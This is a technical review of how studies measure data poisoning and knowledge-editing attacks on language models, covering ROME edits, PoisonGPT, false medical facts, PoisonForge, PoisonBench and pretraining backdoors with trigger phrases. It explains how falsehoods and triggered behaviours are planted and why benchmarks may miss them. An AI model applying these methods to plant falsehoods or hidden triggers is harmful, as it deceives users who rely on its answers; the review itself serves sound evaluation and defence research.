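| Logical generalisation | Prince is also a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
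| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

Methods that edit weights averaged between 38% and 66% across these criteria, depending on the model and the set of facts. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but much lower on most other criteria. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", gave better results overall than editing the weights.

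The relation specificity results are the most worrying for anyone who assumes that an edit changes only the target fact. Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so an edit with no side effects would score 100%. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.6%. CounterFact had shown little damage from ROME on the same model, but it tests facts about neighbouring subjects, whereas relation specificity tests other facts about the edited subject. ROME writes to the subject's key, so it makes sense that the damage is concentrated on facts about that subject. Part of the gap may also come from scoring, since RippleEdits requires the model to write the right answer and CounterFact only compares two probabilities.

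Edited models that failed RippleEdits tests often made new errors instead of repeating the old answer. In a sample of 200 failures by the open model LLaMA after ROME edits, the model kept the old answer in 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and wrote a different wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%.

RippleEdits scores only edits that succeeded, which makes methods hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 edits under several conditions, and between 18 and 99 of them succeeded, depending on the condition. The paper warns against comparing the scores directly, because each is an average over a different set of edits.

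MQuAKE, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), tests more distant consequences of an edit, using questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the model should give a new answer when asked who is married to the British prime minister. Zhong and colleagues worded each question in three ways and accepted a correct answer to any of them.

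Even with this lenient rule, GPT-J edited with ROME answered only 7.4% of the chain questions correctly, although it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts. Before editing, it answered 40.5% correctly, judged by the original facts. When prompted to reason step by step, the edited model reached 19.9%. In September 2024 the researchers corrected conflicts between facts in the 3,000-question subset used for these tests, so scores on the old and new versions may differ.

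Low scores on chain questions mean that an attacker's falsehood has limited reach and that a tester could find the inconsistency. Accuracy alone doesn't show which matters more, because the answers marked wrong could be the old, true ones or nonsense. Stronger edits are not an easy fix. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tried writing edits into several layers of GPT-J and stopped at six because the CounterFact scores were clearly failing.

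### PoisonGPT and a test of toxicity

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin (2023) showed how an attacker could use ROME. They edited GPT-J to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, under the name of GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. Its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points, from which they concluded that evaluation could hardly detect the edit.

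The result doesn't support such a broad conclusion. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise toxic statements, and there is no reason to expect an edit about the moon landing to impair that ability. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed the change. Huynh and Hardouin don't report testing related facts, such as who else walked on the moon or what Gagarin did, and the RippleEdits results suggest that such questions might have revealed more errors.

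They also report only the difference between the two scores. If the original model's accuracy was close to what it would get by always giving the same answer, even a badly damaged model could have matched it.

Other toxicity tests can miss severe damage to a model. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, examined models edited to refuse harmful requests. Many of the replies that an automatic classifier rated as safe were harmless only because they were degenerate, such as the word "Car" repeated over and over.

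*PoisonGPT*'s conclusion that testing is not enough is still partly right, though for a reason its experiment did not test. A tester who doesn't know the targeted fact is unlikely to ask about it, and one wrong answer barely changes a benchmark score. Mithril Security, the company behind *PoisonGPT*, had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it was developing a product to certify where models come from.

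### False medical facts

Han and colleagues' journal article on medical misinformation has 1,025 facts, while the earlier preprint, *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023), has 1,038. In the preprint, they edited GPT-J to accept statements such as that insulin treats hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), which it causes.

| Measure on GPT-J | Before | After |
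|---|---|---|
| False answer more probable, original prompt | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| False answer more probable, paraphrased prompts | 3.9% | 95.0% |
| Contextual score | – | 79.8% |
| Perplexity | 7.82 | 7.82 |

For the contextual score, the model continued prompts about other aspects of the subject, such as "Ramipril acts by". A smaller language model then measured how close the text was in meaning to the false statement. The score is the share of cases in which the text written after the edit was closer than the text written before it. If the edit had only changed the wording at random, the score would be about 50%, so 50% is a better baseline for the 79.8% than zero. Closeness also depends on shared vocabulary, and a text that denied the false statement could still count as close to it.

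Perplexity was the preprint's only measure of the edits' effects outside the target. It shows that the edits did not make ordinary medical text less predictable to the model. This is not enough to support the abstract's claim that performance on other biomedical tasks "remains intact", because perplexity averages over every token in a text. A model could start giving wrong answers about related drugs without a visible change in that average.

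The journal version by Han and colleagues added a locality test but also changed the definition of success, so its success rates are not comparable with those in the earlier version. Success is now the share of tokens in the model's answer that match the false answer. "Hyperglycemia" and "hypoglycemia" may share tokens, so the success score could be above zero even when the model gives the true answer.

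The journal version also includes an experiment with questions from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers wrote 1,048 false statements related to the questions and used them to edit Llama 3 8B, which then changed its answers to 36.0% of the questions. They take this as a sign that the attack worked. But a changed answer isn't necessarily the one the attacker wanted, and the researchers would need a comparison with harmless edits to show how many answers change after any edit. If they applied all the edits to one model at once, general damage to the model could also explain many of the changes.

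### Broader tests after a single edit

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared harmful edits with harmless ones. They planted common misconceptions, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and specialised falsehoods with rare technical terms. After editing with ROME, Llama 3 8B gave the false answer to 90% of direct questions about the common misconceptions, up from 1%, and to 52% of those about the specialised falsehoods, up from 2%. Results varied widely between models. On Alpaca 7B, ROME reached only 45% for the common misconceptions.

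They then tested the edited Llama on four general benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy over five separate edits.

| Llama 3 8B | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | NLI (inference) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.40% | 35.81% | 85.00% | 99.60% |
| ROME, false fact | 61.12% | 35.24% | 84.96% | 99.56% |
| ROME, correction of an error | 59.92% | 35.88% | 84.80% | 99.44% |

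The harmful edits did no more damage than the corrections, so scores on these benchmarks did not distinguish the two. This is better evidence of stealth than the ToxiGen result, because two of the tests concern knowledge and the corrections show the effect of editing itself. The maths result deserves less weight because 99.6% accuracy is suspiciously high for a model of this size and date. If the scoring accepted almost any reply, it would also have missed damage.

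In another experiment, they planted a single sentence in Llama, such as "Poor performer in math is female". The model then gave more biased answers to unrelated questions, including some about race and religion.

### Supplying part of the answer during the test

By 2025, many editing studies reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that these studies' testing methods inflated the results. They mainly criticize practices built around token matching, not CounterFact's original comparison of two probabilities.

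Some tests of edited models use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding tokens at each step. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married. Under teacher forcing, the test supplies "Horacio" and checks whether the model predicts "Coppola" next, even if the model would have begun with another name. When a user asks the question, the model must produce the whole name itself. Many studies also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides whatever the model would have written next.

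Yang and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time when testing edits to Llama 3 8B. The table shows results for three editing methods, from the usual test to a more realistic one in which GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct preceding tokens supplied, score by matching tokens | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 96.7% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
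| AI judge replaces token matching | 95.4% | 88.6% | 100.0% |
| Answer runs to a natural stopping point | 47.8% | 46.1% | 20.2% |
| Task instruction added to the prompt | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Cutting off the answer matters far more here than teacher forcing, the factor emphasized in the abstract. Removing teacher forcing lowers scores by at most 4 points, while letting the answer continue lowers them by 42 to 80. When the prompt includes an instruction, teacher forcing has a larger effect, at 8 to 14 points for these methods, but it is still smaller than the effect of cutting off the answer.

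The effect of an attack depends on what the model writes after the planted answer. In one example, the model gives the desired name, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and then keeps repeating it. This is a poor result for a correction, but an attacker would still have put the chosen answer in front of the user, although the repetition might make the user suspicious. In other examples, the extra text is irrelevant or contradicts the answer. A test for poisoning should therefore record separately whether the false answer appears and whether the whole reply is plausible.

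The study's headline success rate, 38.5% against about 96% in earlier work, also needs care when applied to poisoning. It is an average over six methods on Llama 2 7B, one of which succeeded only 1.2% of the time, while ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time. It also comes from edits that correct a model's errors. On CounterFact, where edits insert falsehoods, ROME still succeeded in 84% to 88% of cases under realistic conditions across three models, but in only 42% to 49% when the questions were reworded. The results for reworded questions would matter more to an attacker who can't predict how users will phrase a question.

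### Damage from repeated edits

A single edit may leave general ability almost intact, but damage builds up with further edits. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested four editing methods on eight kinds of task, including maths, summarisation and dialogue. Scores fluctuated and tended to fall as the number of edits grew. One method, which changes individual neurons linked to a fact, reduced performance to nearly zero on every task after a single edit. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports a stark decline after only 10 edits with the editing method MEND.

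Yang and colleagues made up to 1,000 edits, one after another. Under realistic conditions, models edited with ROME then gave the desired answer to about 0.1% of the edited questions and lost nearly all of the unrelated answers the study checked. Fine-tuning did best, with an average success rate of about 40%, but also damaged unrelated answers. When the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits to one model in batches of 20, later batches erased much of what earlier ones had inserted.

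An attacker who uses these methods to plant hundreds of falsehoods therefore risks breaking the model, and an ordinary benchmark would reveal the damage. The collapse is little evidence about what happens when an attacker has only one target. Given the collapse, a study that tests 1,000 facts in 1,000 separately edited models does not show that one model could hold them all.

Editing researchers have responded mainly with methods that disturb the model less. Gu and colleagues proposed zeroing all but the largest relative changes in each edit, which reduced the side effects while retaining over 94% of editing performance. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* proposes limiting how much each new edit can disturb the model. With this limit, a model edited 100 times with MEMIT performed close to the unedited model. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*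 (2025) traces the damage to noise that pushes the edited weights away from their original values.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that after up to 4,000 successive edits, older methods had lost much of their editing performance and models' general ability tended to decline. The paper's own method largely preserved Llama 3 8B's performance on other tasks. If that result also holds for planted falsehoods, testers can no longer count on general damage to expose a heavily edited model.

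Papers differ in how they score edited models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* grades the text its models generate on RippleEdits, while *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* still defines success on CounterFact by comparing the probabilities of two answers.

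## Fine-tuning experiments: attack rate, spillover and benchmark scores

Poisoning fine-tuning data gives an attacker less direct control than editing a model's weights, because the effect depends on what the model learns from the poisoned examples. That can vary with the model, the task and the particular examples, so researchers usually train many poisoned models and summarise the results. The way they summarise them can make the same experiment look alarming or modest.

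### Mean and worst-case attack success

Sun and colleagues built the PoisonForge benchmark to test attacks in which the type of task is the trigger. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmless examples from 20 tasks plus 10 poisoned examples from one other task. In the main experiment, that task was writing a poem from a title, and the poisoned poems contained something the attacker wanted to insert.

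The researchers varied the attack in three ways. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. It was either one fixed term, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as the countries of Central America. It appeared either once or five times in each poisoned poem. This makes 16 configurations per model, or 192 in total. The researchers gave each poisoned model 500 new titles, generated poems for the full set three times, and counted how many contained the planted content.

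| Model | Mean attack success over 16 configurations | Highest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33.7% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 46.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen 2 14B | 52.2% | 90.5% |
| All 12 models | 38.8% | 91.5% |

The headline figure could therefore be 38.8% or 91.5%. The abstract instead reports that 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configuration. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. Qwen 3 4B looks slightly safer than Gemma 2 9B by the mean, but much less safe by the maximum.

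The maximum is more relevant to an attacker who can try several configurations on a copy of the model and use the best one. The mean is the expected result for an attacker who picks one at random, which few would do. It also depends on which configurations the researchers included. Planting five mentions of any male pop singer, for example, reached only 12.7% on average, while five mentions of any recent year reached 77.9%.

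However, reporting the maximum favours lucky runs. Sun and colleagues trained most configurations only once. When they repeated training with three random seeds on three models, the averages over the four types of content were fairly stable, with standard deviations below 7 points. Single configurations varied more. For example, five mentions of a fixed name in Gemma 2 9B averaged 63.7%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. That model's highest score is only just above 70%, so a different seed could easily turn "11 of 12" into "10 of 12". One remedy would be to select the best configuration with one seed and report its success rate with another.

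The total number of runs is unclear, because the paper reports about 550 training runs but analyses 864 configurations. The larger figure includes two other target tasks, on which attacks were less successful. The mean success rate was 22.0% for expanding a summary into a story and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts.

### What a search for the planted word counts

PoisonForge measures attack rates with a program that searches each output for the planted term as a whole word. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) similarly measured the percentage of responses that mention a target phrase, and neither measure counts repetitions within a response. Matching whole words avoids some false hits. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), which concerns instructions hidden in the text a model reads, found that plain substring searches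 picked up harmless uses of common words. On the same test, model judges often flagged legitimate one-word replies, such as "yes", as signs of an attack.

A whole-word search still misses variants. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it does not count "Guatemalan" as "Guatemala", which may lead them to underestimate attack success. Capital letters may cause a similar problem. According to the paper, the poisoned examples print fixed terms in capitals, but the search for places and names is case-sensitive and looks for "Guatemala". If the program followed these rules exactly, it would count a poem containing "GUATEMALA" as a failed attack.

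String matching also counts an answer that denies the false claim as a successful attack, which can change a result considerably. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined a defence for systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker had planted false documents. By string matching, the defence prevented 20 successful attacks and introduced 20 new ones, so it appeared to have no net benefit. A check of what the answers asserted found that it had actually prevented 16 and introduced 6.

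The distinction matters less for PoisonForge, where the attacker only wants the word "Guatemala" to appear. But a poem can mention Guatemala without saying anything false, so the 91.5% does not measure how often the attack plants falsehoods.

### Spillover to other tasks

To measure spillover, Sun and colleagues ran the same word search on 500 outputs from harmless tasks, 10 from each of 50 tasks that were not in the training data. The planted content appeared in 0.47% of outputs on average. The abstract's statement that leakage "remains below 0.5%" is true of this average but not of every model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.38% and Mistral 7B 1.33%, and the highest rate for a single configuration was 6.6%.

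An average over 50 tasks can also hide spillover that is concentrated in a few of them. If a model inserted the planted word into every output for one task and into no other outputs, its spillover rate would be only 2%. Separate rates for each task would show this, and the tasks most similar to the target would be the most informative. For example, a model poisoned on poems could be tested on the two story tasks, which would be similar to the near-trigger tests used for backdoors.

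The original models never produced the planted content on the harmless tasks, so Sun and colleagues attribute all the spillover to poisoning. They are probably right for a term like "Guatemala", although the study has no control model trained on clean data to confirm it. The zero rate applies only to the harmless tasks, not to poems, where a word such as "birds" sometimes appears without poisoning.

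A follow-up paper, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), addresses both issues. Its detection method discounts words that come from the prompt or that the base model also uses on the same task. The researchers also ran the method on 30 models fine-tuned without poison to check how often it raised a false alarm.

### Benchmark changes without their signs

The third part of PoisonForge compares the 12 poisoned models with their originals on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. Across the 36 pairs of scores, the absolute difference averaged 1.0 percentage point and never exceeded 3.4. The table gives the signed differences, calculated from the study's individual scores, to show whether each score rose or fell.

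| Benchmark | Mean absolute change | Mean change | Models that lost points | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | −0.4 | 9 of 12 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| HellaSwag | 1.0 | −0.2 | 7 of 12 | −2.4 | +1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.5 | +0.9 | 3 of 12 | −2.0 | +3.4 |

The 3.4-point change was a gain, by Qwen 2 14B on ARC-Challenge. The largest loss was 2.4 points, by Gemma 2 9B on HellaSwag. The paper's conclusion says that benchmark scores drop by at most 1 percentage point, which confuses the average change with the largest one. The mean absolute change can also overstate the damage, because it counts gains as well as losses. Mistral 7B has the highest mean absolute change of any model, at 2.0 points, but that figure combines losses of 1.4 and 2.0 points with a gain of 2.6.

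Sun and colleagues consider the changes consistent with random fluctuation, but they give no error bars. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, and the test should have detected a general two-point loss in any one model. ARC-Challenge has only 1,172 test questions and a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could miss a loss of that size.

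The benchmark results also come from only one configuration, that used five mentions of the fixed year 1997, with one poisoned model for each original. The 91.5% success rate came from a different configuration, in which any recent year counted. The study therefore doesn't show that the model with the highest attack success kept its general abilities, though it probably did, since the training was similar.

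### Separate scores for attack success and stealth

An earlier benchmark, *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), covers preference learning, a stage of fine-tuning in which a model learns people's preferences from pairs of responses. In 3% of the pairs, the researchers added the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompt and a mention of Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration to the preferred response. They tested 22 models and compared each poisoned model with a clean version trained with the same settings.

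If $f$ is the share of replies that mention the planted term, the two scores are

$$\text{AS} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - |f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}|.$$

AS is attack success and SS is the stealth score. The frequencies $f_{\text{trigger}}$ and $f_{\text{no trigger}}$ come from the poisoned model, and $f_{\text{clean}}$ comes from the control.

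In one case, the poisoned Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla in 485 of 8,552 replies to prompts with the trigger, while the clean version mentioned it in 5. Attack success is 485/8,552 − 5/8,552, or 5.6%. The stealth score is 99.53%, and the missing 0.47% is equivalent to about 40 replies. Since the clean model produced only 5 mentions, the poisoned one must have produced about 45 without the trigger, or about nine times the normal rate. For a word that rarely comes up, the stealth score stays close to 100% even when spillover is large in relative terms.

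Average attack success ranged from 0.67% for Yi 1.5 9B to 81.90% for Qwen 1.5 14B. Average stealth ranged only from 92.8% to 99.9%, so the product of the two scores is close to the attack score. The text gives the top attack success as 81.34%, but that figure is the product.

These differences are weak evidence that some models resist poisoning. Llama 3 8B scored 5.6% for Tesla but 86.1% for Trump, and its Tesla score ranged from 5.1% to 96.6% across eight triggers. Phi-2, a small model that averaged only 3.6%, reached 86.4% when Fu and colleagues poisoned an earlier stage of fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate single responses. A low score may therefore mean only that one version of the attack failed. The main results also give a single figure for each combination of model and planted term, without error bars, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

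The stealth score also does not cover prompts that resemble the trigger, which the researchers tested separately. In an attack designed to make Llama 3 8B less helpful, the exact trigger lowered the helpfulness score by 48.0 points. Six paraphrases, such as "What are your thoughts?", lowered it by 2.4 to 19.2 points.

The same type of attack reduced truthfulness scores by 1.9 to 20.1 points, depending on the model. These scores come from a reward model, which is trained to rate responses. It rates how truthful a reply seems without comparing the reply with a known answer, so the lower scores are weak evidence of whether the poisoned models had learned false facts.

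Fu and colleagues tested for side effects by asking GPT-4o-mini to compare replies from three models with the dataset's preferred responses on 100 prompts. The clean Qwen 1.5 14B won 58% of the comparisons for helpfulness, and its four poisoned versions won between 26% and 51%. With so few prompts, a difference of less than about 14 points could be chance, so the test could detect only a large loss. The test also did not isolate general ability, because it used prompts with the trigger. An irrelevant mention of Trump makes a reply less helpful even if the model is otherwise undamaged.

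Replies that contained the planted term also differed in tone between models. For Qwen 1.5 14B, 56% of the replies mentioning Tesla were positive and 9% were negative, compared with 26% and 24% for Phi-2. This difference would matter to a company seeking free publicity, but the attack success score doesn't measure it.

### Errors about a single fact

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, come closer to measuring factual accuracy. They took true texts, changed one detail, such as a date, a place or a name, and fine-tuned models on many versions of the altered text. They chose 10 pairs of topics, each with a well-known and an obscure member from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. Their measure is the rise in the error rate:

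$$\Delta\mathcal{E} = \frac{\text{wrong answers after the attack}}{\text{questions asked}} - \text{error rate before the attack}.$$

With 200 poisoned samples, the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known topics and 53.6 points for obscure ones. The abstract's figure of 54.6% is apparently the relative difference between these two increases, although that difference is 53.6% when calculated from the published numbers.

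The measure counts every wrong answer, including those that do not match the planted one, so it shows how much correct knowledge was lost, not how often the attack succeeded. Subtracting the earlier error rate also gives the two groups different maximum possible increases, because a model that already answered 40% of questions incorrectly can get worse by at most 60 points. If the model initially knew less about the obscure topics, the true gap in vulnerability could be larger than the reported one.

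The baseline is the model before the attack, and there was no control model trained only on clean data. The researchers did compare their attack, which plants a single consistent falsehood, with a cruder one that introduced random errors in several places. With 99 clean documents for each poisoned one, the single-fact attack raised the error rate by 32.8% more than the crude attack for well-known topics, and by 65.4% more for obscure ones. The crude attack thus did about 75% and 60% as much damage, so much of the loss did not require a consistent falsehood.

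Each result is an average of 10 trials covering 10 topics. The paper doesn't make clear whether every trial involved a new training run or some only repeated the questions.

The attack also damaged knowledge of related subjects. When errors about Nvidia rose by about 42 points, errors about its competitor AMD rose by about 15, roughly four times the increase for unrelated topics. Attacks on obscure topics raised errors about related topics by less than 7.5 points, even when errors about the target rose by about 65. PoisonForge's word search would not detect this damage, because a wrong answer about AMD need not contain the planted detail about Nvidia.

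Peng and colleagues report that scores on two general benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), fell by less than 2%. The table shows these scores, along with those for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Test | 8B, no poison | 8B, 200 samples | 8B, 250 samples | 70B, no poison | 70B, 200 samples | 70B, 250 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.3 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
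| GPQA | 30.3 | 29.6 | 29.3 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.8 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 64.6 | 63.7 | 63.4 |

The claim is correct in percentage points. At the highest dose, the 8B model lost 3.3% of its original GPQA score. GPQA could hardly have shown more, because its main version has only 448 questions and the 8B model started five points above the 25% expected from guessing.

MMLU is more sensitive, and its scores suggest a small but real loss of general ability. They fell gradually as the dose increased, by 1.2 points for the 8B model and 1.6 for the 70B model. At 250 samples, both models also scored below their starting values on all four of the other tests. Larger doses meant more training as well as more false content, and there was no control trained on clean data, so it isn't clear which caused the decline. These benchmark results come from attacks on well-known topics, so they don't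 show how attacks on obscure topics, where the error rate rose most, affected general ability.

### What carries over to larger training runs

In fine-tuning experiments, a few poisoned examples can be enough to change a model, but the success rate depends heavily on the conditions. PoisonForge's main results use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Sun and colleagues updated all the weights in three of the models, mean attack success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They suggest that full training dilutes the effect of the poison. Full training also used a learning rate ten times lower, which could account for some of the difference.

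The findings carried over only partly to other tasks. A simple classifier, trained on the poem results, predicted whether a configuration's attack success would be low, medium or high. It was right 71.2% of the time for models it had not seen, but only 47.9% and 37.8% of the time on the two story tasks, where it overestimated success. The configurations ranked in largely the same order across tasks, so rankings may be more useful than absolute rates for predicting the results of a different training run.

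Extrapolating from the dose is risky too. Fu and colleagues fitted a formula relating the frequency of the planted term, $f$, to the poisoned share of the data, $r$. For Tesla and Qwen 1.5 14B, it is

$$\log f = 153.99\,r - 7.36.$$

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. But with natural logarithms, which fit the clean models' results, their formula for this case predicts only about one extra mention in 8,552 replies at 0.1% poison, a 17% increase. At higher doses, the formulas can give impossible results. The one for Trump and Llama 3 8B predicts that 189% of replies will mention him at 3% poison, while the measured figure was 86.5%.

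The share of poisoned data may also be the wrong quantity to extrapolate from. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share in both pretraining and fine-tuning. PoisonForge can't separate the two effects, because its small test with 20 poisoned examples instead of 10 doubled both the number and the share.

Evidence about model size is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that models with 70 or 72 billion parameters were more resistant than those with 7 or 8 billion, while *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* found larger models more susceptible to planted phrases. PoisonForge found no significant relationship, and in PoisonBench larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others. The studies planted different things and used different training methods, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but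 we can't reliably use them to predict how vulnerable a much larger model would be.

Larger runs also contain far more clean data, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen an attack. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 number lists written by a model under instructions to answer in German. Every prompt included the name Michael, and no list contained any German. The resulting model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists from prompts without that name, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. More training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

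Their explanation is that when every training example includes the trigger, nothing in the data links the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task, whereas clean examples of the same task provide that contrast. The effect disappeared when they removed the trigger, and unrelated clean data did not produce it. A small experiment with only poisoned data can therefore seriously underestimate a backdoor, but this result is not evidence that the same holds for a false fact planted without a trigger. Peng and colleagues used no trigger, and their main findings held when they added 49 or 99 clean documents for each poisoned one. However, their clean text came from a general Wikipedia collection, and a large training run would also include many true statements about the targeted fact.

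## Pretraining experiments with poisoned and clean copies

Fine-tuning experiments start from a model that someone else trained, often on text that outsiders can't inspect. That text states the truth about the targeted fact an unknown number of times, which probably affects how easily a falsehood can replace it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training two models from scratch on separate copies of the same text, only one of which is poisoned. If both models then go through the same later training, any difference between them beyond the normal variation between runs comes from the poison.

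Pretraining both a poisoned and a clean copy of a model takes a lot of computation. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as much text and about a hundred times as much computation. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretraining one model with 4 billion parameters took four and a half days on 16 high-end GPUs. Researchers therefore keep the models small and limit the number of clean copies they train.

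The table compares that paper with three other studies. In one of them, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical claims in The Pile, a public collection of training text.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Clean copies | Main sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604M to 7B | 100B | Yes | A different measure for each of four attacks |
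| Souly and colleagues | 600M to 13B | 6B to 260B | None | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
| Alber and colleagues | 1.3B and 4B | 31B and 105B | Yes | Clinicians' judgments of harm |
| *Agentic Backdoors* | 0.6B to 4B | 100B | One per size, for 12 poisoned models | Attacker's command in any of 32 outputs |

Souly and colleagues trained the most models, 72. They used eight combinations of model size and amount of text, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and trained every version three times. But they list no model with zero poisoned documents. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger, which is enough to detect a reaction to it. A clean model might also react to an odd string, but this seems unlikely here, because the attack failed in the models with 100 poisoned documents. The lack of clean copies matters more for measuring general ability. If poison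 had made a model worse at everything, both outputs would have suffered, so comparing them could miss the damage.

### Perplexity thresholds

Both Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues tested a denial-of-service attack, in which a trigger makes the model write gibberish. They measured it by perplexity. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, this is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

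Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so its value depends on the model that supplies them. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and their gibberish threshold of 100 could be stricter or more lenient under another model.

The experiments measured the share of replies classified as gibberish. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, up to 100% of replies to prompts containing the trigger were gibberish, even after the model was later trained as a chatbot. Without the trigger, poisoned and clean models produced similar shares of gibberish.

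Souly and colleagues instead judged the attack by average perplexity. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

Average perplexity can hide how many outputs changed. Suppose that normal text has a perplexity of 20 and that the trigger produces gibberish with a perplexity of 2,000 in one output out of ten. The average is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 218. This is a rise of 198, almost four times the threshold, although 90% of the outputs are normal. Reporting the share of gibberish outputs, here 10%, alongside the average would distinguish a backdoor that always works from one that works only occasionally but greatly raises perplexity when it does.

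Broken text can also have low perplexity. A model stuck repeating one phrase produces very predictable text, which can score as well as good prose. Perplexity is also nearly useless for telling whether an attack has planted a false fact, since "The capital of France is Marseille" is a fluent sentence.

### False comparisons and harmful medical text

Zhang and colleagues tested false beliefs with 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, and 50 comparisons of competing products. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one response favouring the attacker's choice and one favouring the alternative. The researchers trained on 40 of the questions and held out 10. An attack succeeded on a held-out question if the model gave the attacker's response a higher probability.

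In the published examples, the two responses contain the same words with the names swapped, so they are about equally long. This avoids most of the length problem that affects similar comparisons. The clean models are essential for the product pairs, because neither answer is correct and an ordinary model will favour one brand anyway. The poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice more often than the clean models did for both facts and products, including after later training.

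The implications for misinformation on the web are less clear. The 100 pairs had only 4,000 training questions, and the poison budget was 100 million tokens, or about 25,000 tokens per question if the researchers used all of it. The published example is a single short question and answer, so the model may have seen each dialogue hundreds of times. The preference carried over to new wording in the held-out questions, but these came from the same generator and concerned the same pairs.

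At least one model also stated a planted falsehood. After its full training, a poisoned 7B model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave their areas as 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. Both figures are far too low. They fit the planted belief, but a clean model of this quality might also get the areas wrong, so the example doesn't show that the poison produced the figures.

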